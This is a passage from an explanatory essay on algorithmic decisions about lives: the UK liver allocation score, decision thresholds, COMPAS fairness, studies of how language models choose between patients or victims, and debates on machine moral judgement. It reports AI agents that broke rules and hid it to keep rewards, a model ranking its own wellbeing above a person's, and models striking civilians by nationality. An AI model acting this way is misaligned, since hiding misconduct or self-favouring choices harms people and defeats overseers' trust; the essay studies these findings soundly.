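The scheme has also had some success. After it began, death rates evened out across age groups and short-term deaths on the waiting list fell. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then, the yearly figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the worst year under the scheme was worse than any of the earlier years and the period includes the pandemic.

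A defender can also say that a dying 65-year-old has as strong a claim to a liver as a dying 30-year-old. Others believe that everyone should have a chance to reach old age before anyone gets extra years, which ethicists call the fair-innings argument. Better survival models would not settle this disagreement.

Even routine maintenance of the score involved choices. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021) reports that an attempt to update the model produced unexpected results. The statisticians therefore examined which years' patients should serve as the baseline, and the advisory group switched to those who had registered between 2013 and 2016. In May 2023 the organisation set the effect of being in hospital to zero in the non-cancer models, although that factor was statistically significant. The computer also uses a lottery, which gives a liver a 10 percent chance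 of going first to a separate list for patients with less typical conditions. It ranks these patients by waiting time. The percentage reflects their share of registrations, and basing it on that share is one idea of fairness among several.

In 2025 a committee reviewed the whole scheme. Its draft recommendations appear in *NLOS*, a response from PSC Support, a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in patients' twenties or thirties. The committee proposed that the score should be based on need, include quality of life and no longer use age as an unadjusted variable, and that patients should be able to appeal. This would move the scheme back towards need, which the original working group had passed over in favour of benefit. The charity supports the change but agrees with the committee that no validated tool yet exists for measuring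 quality of life in this setting, so the designers will need another proxy.

In December 2025, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished and that implementation would begin under Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the Lancet letter, and Lisa Mumford. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranks most adults by the Transplant Benefit Score, which uses age as an input.

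### How high a score justifies acting

The supply of livers sets the cutoff, because offers stop when the organs run out. Other systems need a *decision threshold*, the score above which the system, or the person using it, acts. A hospital that screens patients for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, could treat everyone with even a slight chance of having it, or only those who almost certainly do.

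Suppose a program estimates that a patient has sepsis with probability p. Treating someone who doesn't have it is a false alarm, or false positive, and its cost is C_FP. Failing to treat someone who does have it is a miss, or false negative, and its cost is C_FN. If the doctor treats the patient, the treatment is unnecessary with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she doesn't, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Treatment is the better choice when

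(1 − p) × C_FP < p × C_FN

Moving the terms with p to one side gives C_FP < p × (C_FP + C_FN), and therefore

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for treatment is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10 percent. With 100 patients who each have a 20 percent chance of sepsis, treating everyone causes 80 false alarms, or 80 units of harm if each false alarm counts as one. Treating no one causes 20 misses, or 180 units, so treating is better. If the chance is only 5 percent, treating everyone causes 95 units of harm and treating no one causes 45, so it is better to wait.

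Medical records may show how often untreated sepsis kills and how often antibiotics cause harm, but somebody has to judge how much worse a death is than a week of side effects. A programmer who leaves the treatment threshold at 50 percent, a common default in software, has in effect judged that missing a case of sepsis is no worse than giving antibiotics needlessly, and few doctors would accept that. A court that thought it nine times as bad to jail a harmless person as to release a dangerous one would need to be at least 90 percent sure that someone was dangerous before jailing them.

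The rule simplifies by assuming that the program's probabilities are accurate, that correct decisions have no downside, and that an error is equally bad for everyone it harms. It also adds up the harm from errors regardless of who suffers it. With sepsis, both errors harm the patient, who could in principle say which she fears more. With bail, a false alarm puts the defendant in jail and a miss harms some future victim. Whoever sets the bail threshold is trading one person's liberty against another's safety, and can't settle the matter by asking either of them.

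### Can the scientist just report the probability?

Philosophers of science debated thresholds long before hospitals used software to detect sepsis. In *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Richard Rudner argued that scientists make value judgements as part of doing science. He started from the premise that accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. Before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, we would want to be very sure, because people could die if we were wrong.

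Philosophers now discuss this as *inductive risk*, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim, which forces people to judge which error is worse. Researchers face the same choice when they test whether a chemical causes cancer. With a looser standard of statistical significance, they will label more harmless chemicals as dangerous but miss fewer that do cause cancer.

Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* that scientists should assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave accepting or rejecting them to others. For example, a chemist can report a 2 percent chance that a batch of medicine is toxic, and the health ministry can decide whether to destroy the batch.

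This division of labour suits scoring systems, many of which produce probabilities anyway. It also allows the same forecast to serve several decisions. A 30 percent chance that a defendant will miss his court date is a good reason to send him a text message but probably not to lock him up. A developer who builds in one threshold will get at least one of those decisions wrong. A defender of the neutrality thesis could also adopt Jeffrey's view and say that the program only measures, leaving the value judgements to its users.

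Rudner had anticipated the objection. He argued that a chemist who reports 2 percent has still accepted the hypothesis that 2 percent is the right figure. This seems a little hasty, because being 2 percent confident of something is different from accepting a claim about one's confidence. Isaac Levi objected on other grounds, arguing that only decisions about how to act require value judgements, and that scientists as such need only decide what to believe. John Norton, in *Epistemic Virtues*, also denies that Rudner's paper establishes its conclusion.

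Heather Douglas's better reply to Jeffrey is that the judgements begin before anyone calculates a probability. In a 2000 paper she discussed studies of dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, in which pathologists had to decide whether slides of rat livers showed tumours. Some slides were ambiguous, and counting those as tumours makes the chemical look more dangerous than leaving them out does. Douglas argues that scientists should consider the consequences of misjudging such slides when they set their standards of proof.

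The data behind scoring systems have many ambiguous cases of this kind. A hospital's records show sepsis only if a doctor diagnosed it, and a court's records show a new crime only if the police caught someone. Jeffrey's scientist also needs to know which outcome to give a probability for. If the makers of the American health algorithm had reported its forecasts honestly and left every threshold to the hospitals, Black patients would still have ranked too low, because the algorithm forecast cost. Jeffrey is probably right that developers should usually leave the threshold to someone else, but this removes only one of the value judgements, and the rest are harder for the user to see.

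### When groups reoffend at different rates

COMPAS, a program that American courts use, scores defendants on how likely they are to commit another crime. In 2016 reporters at the news organisation ProPublica called it biased against Black people. They found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, it had rated Black people as higher risk much more often than white people. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at similar rates, so a score meant much the same for both groups.

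Both sides could be right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova explains why in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), using an identity that holds for any system that divides people into high and low risk:

FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

- p is now the base rate, the share of a group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high-risk who do reoffend.
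- FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the system rates low-risk.
- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people who don't reoffend but whom the system rates high-risk.

The identity follows from counting. Suppose 300 of 600 defendants will reoffend. With an FNR of 0.35, the system rates 65 percent of those 300, or 195 people, as high-risk. With a PPV of 0.6, those 195 make up 60 percent of everyone rated high-risk, so the high-risk group contains 325 people, 130 of whom will not reoffend. The false-positive rate is those 130 divided by the 300 defendants who will not reoffend, or about 43 percent.

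A second group has 600 defendants, a base rate of 30 percent, and the same PPV and FNR. Of the 180 who will reoffend, the system rates 117 as high-risk. They make up 60 percent of the 195 people with that rating, so the other 78 are false positives. Because 420 people in this group will not reoffend, the false-positive rate is only about 19 percent. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, and the system misses the same share of reoffenders in each, but someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be rated high-risk in the first group.

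Adjusting the system can't remove the conflict. To bring the first group's false-positive rate down to 19 percent while keeping the PPV at 0.6, the system would have to miss about 72 percent of that group's reoffenders instead of 35 percent. It could keep the same miss rate if high-risk ratings became more reliable for the first group than for the second, but then the same rating would mean different things for the two groups. The conflict disappears only if the two groups have the same base rate or if the high-risk ratings are never wrong.

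There is a case for equalising either rate. A judge wants a high-risk rating to mean the same thing for every defendant, which supports Northpointe, while a defendant who would never have reoffended wants his chance of a wrong rating not to depend on his race, which supports ProPublica. The defendant's complaint is serious, but the false-positive rate is an awkward measure of it. If the police started arresting many low-risk people from the first group for petty offences, that group's false-positive rate would fall, even though the system treated every individual as before.

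The threshold rule is also a problem for ProPublica's position. A court that thinks each kind of error is equally bad whoever suffers it should use the same threshold for everyone, but when base rates differ between groups, this will usually produce unequal false-positive rates. To equalise them, the court would need different thresholds, which means treating the same error as worse in one group than in the other. One could argue for that, for example because members of one group were unjustly imprisoned in the past, but this is a moral argument that the company's statisticians can't settle.

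Northpointe's position also has a weakness, because the base rate comes from records of arrests or convictions, not crimes. If the police are more likely to arrest a Black man than a white man for the same conduct, the recorded difference in reoffending is partly a difference in policing. A rating could then be equally reliable at predicting arrests in both groups while exaggerating how dangerous Black defendants are. This is the same problem as using cost to measure need, and Chouldechova's identity can't reveal it because the base rate, p, is one of its inputs.

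### The same choices without a formula

Defenders of scoring systems can accept all of this and point out that people make the same choices without writing them down. A surgeon who picks one patient from a waiting list has some idea of what a liver transplant should achieve, and a judge who refuses bail has some level of risk in mind. Both may make more mistakes about some groups than others. But nobody can look up the judge's threshold, so when the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors compared judges' bail decisions with a program's predictions, they had to infer it from large numbers of past cases.

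A post on a BMJ blog argues that algorithms are useful partly because they require us to state our values and how we weigh them. Its example is a new American system for allocating organs. The designers choose factors such as urgency and predicted survival, give each a weight, and rank patients by the result. Someone who thinks urgency counts for too much can ask for a smaller weight.

The liver score supports this defence. Researchers could run 1,808 patients' records through it and measure how much worse the younger ones did. Nobody could have tested the surgeons who chose patients before 2018 this way. If some of them had favoured the young, or patients who reminded them of their own children, it would have been very hard to prove. The old arrangement also used formulas, since doctors estimated need with statistical measures of severity.

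But people can see the values in a formula only if they can examine it. PSC Support says that patients are anxious and frustrated because they can't understand or query their priority, and it wants a tool that lets them calculate their scores. Exposing a problem also doesn't guarantee that anyone will fix it. PSC Support says that the organisation had left agreed adjustments to the scheme unimplemented for more than five years.

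This defence overlooks that doctors' discretion, though nobody can fully inspect it, is sometimes better for some patients than a formula that researchers can inspect. The UK uses both, and livers from donors whose hearts have stopped mostly go to transplant centres, which choose the patient themselves. PSC Support calls allocation by centres "a lifeline" for some of its patients, because doctors can partly make up for the disadvantage they face under the score. It wants centres to keep this freedom until a revised formula has proved fair.

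Openness probably helps most when a rule is simple. In the UK, children who needed a heart used to rank behind adults whenever the donor was 16 or older. They waited five times as long as adults, and doctors and families protested. On 2 December 2026, NHS Blood and Transplant announced that it would give children significantly higher priority for suitable adult hearts from the following week (The News International, *NHS prioritises children for heart transplants after policy backlash*, 2026). Parents could understand the old heart rule from one sentence, but a young liver patient would have needed the statistical model, 22 facts and some help to find out why an older patient came first.

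## What language models do when asked to choose between lives

The working group behind the UK's liver score compared several ways of ranking patients before it recommended one. Nobody makes such a comparison for a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. If a doctor describes two patients and asks the model who should get an organ, it will often pick one of them, even though nobody at the company that made it considered the case. Researchers have asked models many thousands of such questions to see whether the answers follow a pattern.

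### Where the leanings come from

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a collection of books, articles and web pages. The people who wrote these texts had opinions about who deserves help, and a model that predicts their sentences well will reproduce some of those opinions. If writers mourn dead children at greater length than dead pensioners, the model becomes more likely to complete a sentence about which of the two to save in the child's favour. Some people's writing is also overrepresented in the collection. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) points out that the users of Reddit, a discussion site, are very unlike the wider population.

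In the next stage of training, raters, who may be people or another AI model, compare pairs of answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Rewarding gentle, public-spirited answers to other questions can shift the model's answer about kidneys, even if no rater ever sees a question about kidneys. This may push models well past ordinary opinion. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that the distance between leading closed models' values and the global human average was 87 percent greater than the average distance between humans. The paper attributes this to training signals that amplify whichever values people present most positively.

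Some developers also write down the values they want their models to have. Anthropic has a constitution and OpenAI has a Model Spec, and both companies use these documents in training. The documents mostly state general principles, such as honesty and avoiding harm, so they don't settle whether a heavy drinker of 30 should be saved before a sober man of 70. The model's answer depends on the training text, the ratings and the principles together, and even the developer usually can't tell which mattered most.

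### One kidney, two patients

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked nine models from 2024 and 2025 questions that earlier researchers had asked people. Each question described two patients who needed the same kidney. In the first experiment, the patients differed in age, how much they drank and how many family members depended on them. Each model was given the same 14 pairs 60 times.

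When the patients differed only in age or only in drinking, the models mostly agreed with the human majority and chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker. They matched the majority less reliably when the patients differed in number of dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, but Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to choose the one with fewer.

A second experiment used eight invented patients, each young or old, a rare or frequent drinker, and either otherwise healthy or with skin cancer in remission. People generally put age ahead of drinking, but they might choose an old patient over a young one who drank heavily and had also had cancer. Many models put drinking first. Regardless of the patients' other traits, Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker and both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient.

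On questions that had divided people, the models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours he would work after the transplant, while people cared more about how long he had been waiting. This resembles the argument over the liver scheme, except that no working group decided how the models should weigh these factors.

The models' answers were also much more uniform than people's. Across the 14 pairs, 17 percent of human answers went against the majority choice, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of answers from the models. When the researchers added the option of flipping a coin, people used it in many kinds of cases, while the models hardly ever did. Rewording the option as "I need more information" made little difference.

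This arguably compares a crowd with an individual, since one person asked the same question 60 times might be just as consistent. The researchers reply that a hospital using one model would consult it repeatedly. If a tenth of doctors would favour the older patient, some older patients get a kidney, but perhaps none would if every hospital asked the same model.

### Models and the Moral Machine

The largest human baseline comes from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people made 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid hitting someone. Researchers can give a model similar dilemmas, vary the victims at random, and measure how much each characteristic affects its choices. If a model spares young groups 70 percent of the time and elderly groups 40 percent of the time, averaged over all other characteristics, the effect of age is 0.3.

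They do this for nine factors, including sex, social status, fitness and whether pedestrians are crossing legally. The difference between the model's nine effects (m) and the human ones (h) then becomes a single distance:

D = √[(m₁ − h₁)² + (m₂ − h₂)² + … + (m₉ − h₉)²]

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) measured the distance between people's choices and those of 75 model versions, using up to 10,000 dilemmas for each version. Larger models were closer to people, but having ten times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, reduced the distance by only about 21 percent. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer.

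A model whose choices are closer to people's isn't necessarily better. The nine factors include status and fitness, so a model can score higher by matching any bias people have against the poor or the overweight.

*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (2023), an early version of these tests, excluded every answer that didn't definitely pick one of the two cases. When *Act or Escalate?* (2026) let models pass such decisions on instead of acting, they did so 68 to 100 percent of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the kidney study, where models wouldn't even flip a coin. Perhaps training encourages models to hand a hard decision to somebody else but not to leave a life to chance.

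### Fitting a scale to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to calculate the value of a life implied by a model's choices. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair in both orders and counted the answers.

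To turn the counts into a scale, they assumed that each outcome x has an average value, μ(x), and that its value varies from one asking to the next by a typical amount, σ(x). The model then picks x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

where Φ is the function that gives the area under a bell curve up to a certain point. If the two averages are equal, the probability is 50 percent. If x is ahead by 1 and both σ are 1, the number in the brackets is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and the model should pick x about 76 percent of the time. A computer works backwards from the answers, looking for the values of μ and σ that best reproduce them.

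A good fit means that a model's choices look as if they came from a consistent ranking. The largest models' choices mostly did. They formed cycles, in which a model picks x over y, y over z and then z over x, less than 1 percent of the time.

Exchange rates between lives require another step. For each country, the researchers fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b, to the value of saving N people there. Lives in two countries balance when the two curves reach the same height. If a is the same for both, this happens when

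N₁ / N₂ = exp[(b₂ − b₁) / a]

They found with this method that GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

The exponential makes these figures look more dramatic than the choices behind them. When a is 1, a gap of 0.7 between the two b values gives a rate of two to one, and a gap of 2.3 gives ten to one. The ten-to-one rate was calculated from fitted curves, so it doesn't show that GPT-4o would have chosen each option equally often if asked directly about ten Americans and one Japanese person.

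Models other than GPT-4o also showed the pattern. The blogger Arctotherium later ran an informal test with a similar method, described in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated*. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast was roughly egalitarian about both race and sex.

### Changing the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. Its answers favored some countries over others when it had to express a preference, but it answered "No preference" for every pair when that option was available.

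A model that says it has no preference can still be biased when it has to choose. If an employer sincerely says he has no preference between two equally good applicants, but picks the man whenever he can hire only one, the women still don't get the job. When two patients need one available kidney, one of them has to be chosen, so the forced choice is the one that matters. Khan and colleagues do, however, undermine the idea that forced choices measure how much a model values each life.

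Exchange rates are unstable in newer models too. Trhlik and colleagues repeated a smaller version of the experiment on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but made each question part of a task, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. The overall ranking of the 50 outcomes barely changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For the median pair of outcomes, however, the highest exchange rate across tasks was 2.47 times the lowest, and human lives were among the least stable categories. Claude ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions when it was writing a school essay, but for none of them when it was asked the question without a task.

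*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues, 2026) tested which of two groups five models, including GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, would choose to save. Adding a short cue, such as a remark that the user would prefer to save one group, shifted the choices by an average of 15 percentage points, while simply repeating the question shifted them by about one. In 44 percent of the conditions where a model had seemed neutral, cues shifted its choices more easily toward one group than the other.

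Some cues had the opposite of their intended effect. When asked to choose between saving five young people and six old people, DeepSeek normally chose the six old people. After a cue in favour of the old, it chose the young people in six of eight trials.

Averaging can hide this instability. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two moral violations was worse, for example physical harm or disloyalty. Only 36 of 60 sets of choices fitted a single ranking, even loosely. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking in 26 of 30 comparisons. The test was strict because it counted even a swap between neighbouring violations as a change, and the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning. But some changes were large, such as in one of Grok's sets, where physical harm went from the worst violation to the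 second least bad.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged all the answers, four of the five models appeared to have a clear ranking like most people's, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For three of those models, the averaged ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set of answers. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged answers across different orders of the options, which may have produced some of the coherence they found.

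Some findings hold up despite all this. Models reliably put saving a life above receiving money, and they agree with people when one patient has the better claim in every respect. They also have leanings in particular settings, which can be very large. Fitoussi (2026), in *I gave five AIs the nuclear button*, told models that they led a country at war and could save 1,000 of their own civilians only with a strike that would kill 1,000 enemy civilians. Claude Sonnet 5.5 struck in 27 of 32 trials when the victims were Chinese and in none when they were American. The difference is too large to be chance, though the test was informal, used one scenario, and did not give the same result with Claude Opus 5.5. In a driving test, *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) found that every model yielded less often to pedestrians described as paralysed.

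The evidence doesn't support the claim that a model gives each life a fixed weight across tasks. A defender of the neutrality thesis could argue that models therefore have only habits of response, not values, and this may be right in Pitt's sense of "value". But those habits can still harm a patient, who might be denied a kidney because the doctor typed her name second.

### Could a model be neutral?

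The simplest way to keep a model out of these choices is to have it refuse to make them. This works if somebody else is ready to decide and waiting does no harm, but a donated kidney has to be transplanted soon. The developer also has to decide which questions the model should refuse. Hardly anyone wants a model that won't say whether it is wrong to deny a woman a kidney because of her race. Even a rule of refusing only controversial questions therefore requires the developer to judge which controversies are reasonable.

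A model could instead present several views, such as favouring the sicker patient or favouring the patient with more years to gain. This would help a doctor who has time to think, but someone must choose which views to include, and the doctor still has to pick one. If the system has to act by itself, it could draw at random from several reasonable rankings, so that each is used some of the time. Wasson and colleagues tested whether models already behave as if they did this, and only 13 of 60 sets of choices fitted the pattern.

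Following the user's values seems right when a patient asks about her own treatment. But when a doctor asks which patient should get a kidney, the patients have no say. The approach assumes that whoever is typing is entitled to decide, and two doctors with different values could get opposite answers about the same patients. Current models also don't follow users reliably. When GPT-5.2 chose whom to save without reasoning first, 75 percent of the significant effects of cues shifted its choices away from what the cue favored.

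van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, discuss what anyone who wants to give a robot human values must settle first. Someone has to have the authority to choose the values. They must then choose between a short list, which leaves a lot open to interpretation, and a long one, which may contradict itself. A developer who wants a neutral model faces the same problems, so Leo's worry about a few people determining AI's morality applies to that developer too.

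### Political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and in December the White House budget office told agencies how to put this into contracts. The order forbids developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. Many leanings are unintentional, so a model could comply and still have them. The order also gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, which is itself a political judgement.

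*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) cites a 2024 study by David Rozado, who gave 11 political tests to 24 chatbots and found most of them left of centre. There is a bias to correct, though it is less clear what the correct result would be. Euronews' *AI more critical of Western leaders than autocrats, study finds* (2026) reports an imbalance that many people would also call a bias. But a model that criticised elected leaders and dictators equally would not obviously be neutral, because it would be treating their records as equally bad.

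Developers can get closer to neutrality if they first choose whose preferences the model should match. Mazeika and colleagues retrained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly built from US census profiles. This reduced its political bias, including on questions outside the training set. Dickerson and colleagues similarly trained models on 3,960 decisions about kidney allocation made by 132 people. Training raised one model's accuracy at predicting those people's other decisions from 58 to 77 percent.

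The retrained models also started to flip coins, but more than 60 percent of their flips were in cases where the person had chosen a patient, and they missed over three-quarters of the cases where the person had flipped a coin. Even a model that imitated people's choices perfectly would have reproduced only the views of those 132 people. Similarly, a model that matched the views of an assembly of Americans might seem neutral in Ohio but not in Sweden, where the political centre is different.

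## Whether a machine can judge morally, and whether its decisions violate dignity

Most objections to letting machines decide over lives would no longer apply if the machines improved enough. A language model whose answer changes when a doctor lists two patients in a different order shouldn't choose who gets a kidney, but a later model might not have this fault. Two of the possible reasons for Leo's ban would apply even to a machine that made no mistakes. One is that machines cannot make moral judgements, and the other is that letting a machine decide a person's fate violates that person's dignity.

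### Can people write morality down?

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser defended the objection about judgement in 2015, in a paper on autonomous weapons. They wanted an argument that no advance in technology could overturn and that would not also condemn driverless cars. John Danaher sets out part of it in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015):

1. A weapon can exercise moral judgement only if people can codify moral judgement, meaning reduce it to a complete list of principles.
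2. People cannot codify it.
3. Therefore a weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

This argument supports a ban only if whoever decides to kill in war must exercise moral judgement. Just war theory, the philosophical tradition about when and how people may fight, requires this.

For the second step, Purves and his co-authors rely on philosophers such as John McDowell, who argued in 1979 that "however subtle and thoughtful one was in drawing up the code", applying it mechanically would sooner or later give a result that seemed wrong. Suppose an army programs a weapon to fire on anyone who carries a rifle towards a checkpoint. A farmer carries a rifle to guard his goats, so the army adds an exception for people with animals, and enemy fighters then bring goats to get through. A good sentry would notice the farmer's children running ahead of him, but the weapon would ignore them because nobody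 thought to write a rule about children.

Danaher finds this view of morality plausible but isn't certain of it. He also thinks the first step overlooks machine learning, in which a program works out its own principles from examples. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early case called MedEthEx. A medical ethicist considered situations such as a patient refusing treatment. For each possible response, she rated how strongly it bore on four duties: respecting the patient's choices, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. She also said which response was right. The program then found a procedure that explained all her answers. She didn't have to state the procedure, but somebody had to supply the four duties. Today's language models don't need to be given a list of duties, because they pick up their moral leanings from ordinary text.

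A defender of the argument could reply that a trained model is still a computer program and therefore runs on rules. This is true, but the reply changes the meaning of "codify". If codifying morality means writing down principles a person could state, learned systems don't depend on it, and the first step is false. If it means finding any calculation that gives the right answers, even one with a trillion steps that nobody can read, the first step is true, but McDowell no longer supports the second, because he was discussing codes that people draw up. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued more broadly that computers could never reproduce people's tacit, intuitive knowledge, but programs now recognise faces, and nobody can write down rules for that either.

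Purves and his co-authors accept that they might be wrong about morality or about computers, but they argue that if they are right, their conclusion applies to every future machine as well. That makes the argument ambitious, but no more likely to be sound.

### Acting for the right reasons

Even a machine that always picked the right target might pick it in the wrong way. Purves and his co-authors distinguish factual mistakes, moral mistakes, and practical mistakes in carrying out a decision, such as firing too late. They concede that machines may make fewer factual and practical mistakes than soldiers. Danaher imagines a soldier with sound moral judgement who attacks the wrong target 20 percent of the time because he is slow and the battlefield is confusing. A weapon with no moral judgement attacks the wrong target 5 percent of the time. Over 100 attacks, the soldier attacks the wrong target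 15 more times than the weapon, so it is hard to see why anyone should prefer him.

The philosophers' answer is a second argument:

1. Whoever kills in war must do it for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and these probably require consciousness.
3. Machines have no such mental states.
4. Therefore machines cannot kill for the right reasons, even when they kill the right people.

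To support the first step, they describe a sociopath who obeys every rule of engagement although other people's deaths mean nothing to him, and a racist who enlists to kill members of a group he hates but attacks only legitimate targets. They expect us to be uneasy about these men, and more so about a country that had a policy of recruiting them. They think an army of autonomous weapons would be like an army of sociopaths.

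But soldiers with bad motives can fight lawfully. If a racist soldier shoots an enemy machine-gunner in battle, he commits no war crime, even if he enjoys it. His motive shows that he is a bad man and gives his officers good reason to wonder what he will do when nobody is watching. Much of our unease about an army of sociopaths probably comes from this worry, which wouldn't apply to a machine that never made mistakes.

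Two of the three philosophers have since pointed out a further problem with the objection. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants* that it "cuts both ways", because a weapon that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, anyone who cared about motives should want machines to replace them. Simpson (2024) argues in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that the original argument is unsound.

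The argument's defenders never meant it to support an absolute ban. They called a machine's lack of reasons a strong consideration against using it, but one that could be outweighed if the machine did much better than soldiers. A weapon that made no mistakes would be the best candidate for that exception.

### A model against a newspaper ethicist

Many people already think that machines give good moral advice. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), people rated a GPT model's moral explanations as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than those written by ordinary people. The study also compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' letters in The New York Times. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study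 finds*, 900 people rated both sets of advice on 50 dilemmas and judged the model's more morally correct, trustworthy, thoughtful and accurate, and equally nuanced.

These ratings show which advice readers preferred, but readers may have preferred it for reasons other than its moral quality. Appiah writes partly to interest people who don't have the problem in the letter, while the model wrote only to answer it. Style also matters. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations without knowing who or what had written them, and GPT-4's were rated higher than university students'. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* responds by attributing the model's high ratings to its writing style. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus told Scientific American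 that findings about AI's ethical ability should be treated with caution, given how difficult the questions sent to Appiah are.

If the model's advice really is better than Appiah's, that is strong evidence against the claim that machines can't have good moral judgement because nobody can codify it. It is much weaker evidence that the model has reasons of its own. A good book about grief may help a widow more than her brother does, even though the book has no desire to help her. Unlike a book, a model will change its advice if she mentions that she has a small son, so it is sensitive to considerations that a good adviser would treat as reasons. But if acting for a reason also takes belief, desire or consciousness, the quality of the advice doesn't show whether the model has them, because a system without them could have produced the same words.

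### Artificial moral agents

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* argues that a machine can't be both generally intelligent and good unless it makes its own judgements about what is right. This is plausible, because a machine that helps with everything will meet situations its makers didn't foresee. But the argument shows only that such a machine would need to be a moral agent, not that we can build one. For weapons, Dakota Digital Academy's *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* follows the roboticist Ronald Arkin in asking only that they behave better than the average soldier, which a machine could do without being a moral agent.

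The bioethicist Larry Churchill doubts that better reasoning would be enough for a machine to judge morally. In *Can AI be Taught to Respect Ethical Boundaries?* (2026), he argues that ethics also takes emotion, imagination, memory and habit, and that a machine could reason very well about ethical problems but fail to notice one. People acquire this alertness slowly, with mentors to correct them, which is why there are child prodigies in music and mathematics but not in ethics. He cites recent AI agents that broke rules and then hid it to keep their rewards, which he compares to the most elementary stage of human moral motivation. Churchill doesn't rule out that machines could develop beyond this stage, but he sees no reason to expect them to acquire human virtues without human greed.

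Researchers can test whether a machine notices a problem, so a machine might one day pass. In *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, the computer scientist Joseph Sifakis (2026) sets a condition that is harder to test. He holds that, besides behaving well, a trustworthy agent must act intentionally and understand the norms that apply to it.

Harcourt, who defends human distinctiveness without appealing to God, would probably say that even this misses what matters. He responds to the view that intelligence is "substrate neutral", meaning that a silicon chip could have it as well as a brain, by arguing that being human makes the difference, not what a brain encodes. People matter to each other in ways that have nothing to do with how well they think. Someone's dementia is a tragedy and not a technical failure, whereas a robot that stops working is rubbish. People also do everything knowing that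 they were born and will die.

Skerker and colleagues apply a similar idea to killing, arguing that a machine can't understand the value of human life because it has no projects of its own and no sense of its own mortality. They have a point, since a surgeon whose father has died knows something about death that isn't in the mortality tables. But suppose she has to choose between two patients, and a machine that has learned from thousands of surgeons like her faces the same choice. If she chooses differently and is right, the machine has made a mistake, and the objection is about its ability. If they choose the same patient, the result is the same, and her understanding matters only if patients are entitled to have someone with that understanding make the choice.

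### What could the victim complain of?

According to the dignity argument, people do have such an entitlement. Suppose an autonomous drone destroys a fuel truck that a lieutenant is driving towards the front. He was a legitimate target, so an enemy rifleman could lawfully have shot him. For the argument to succeed, the drone's owners must have done something to him that the rifleman would not have done.

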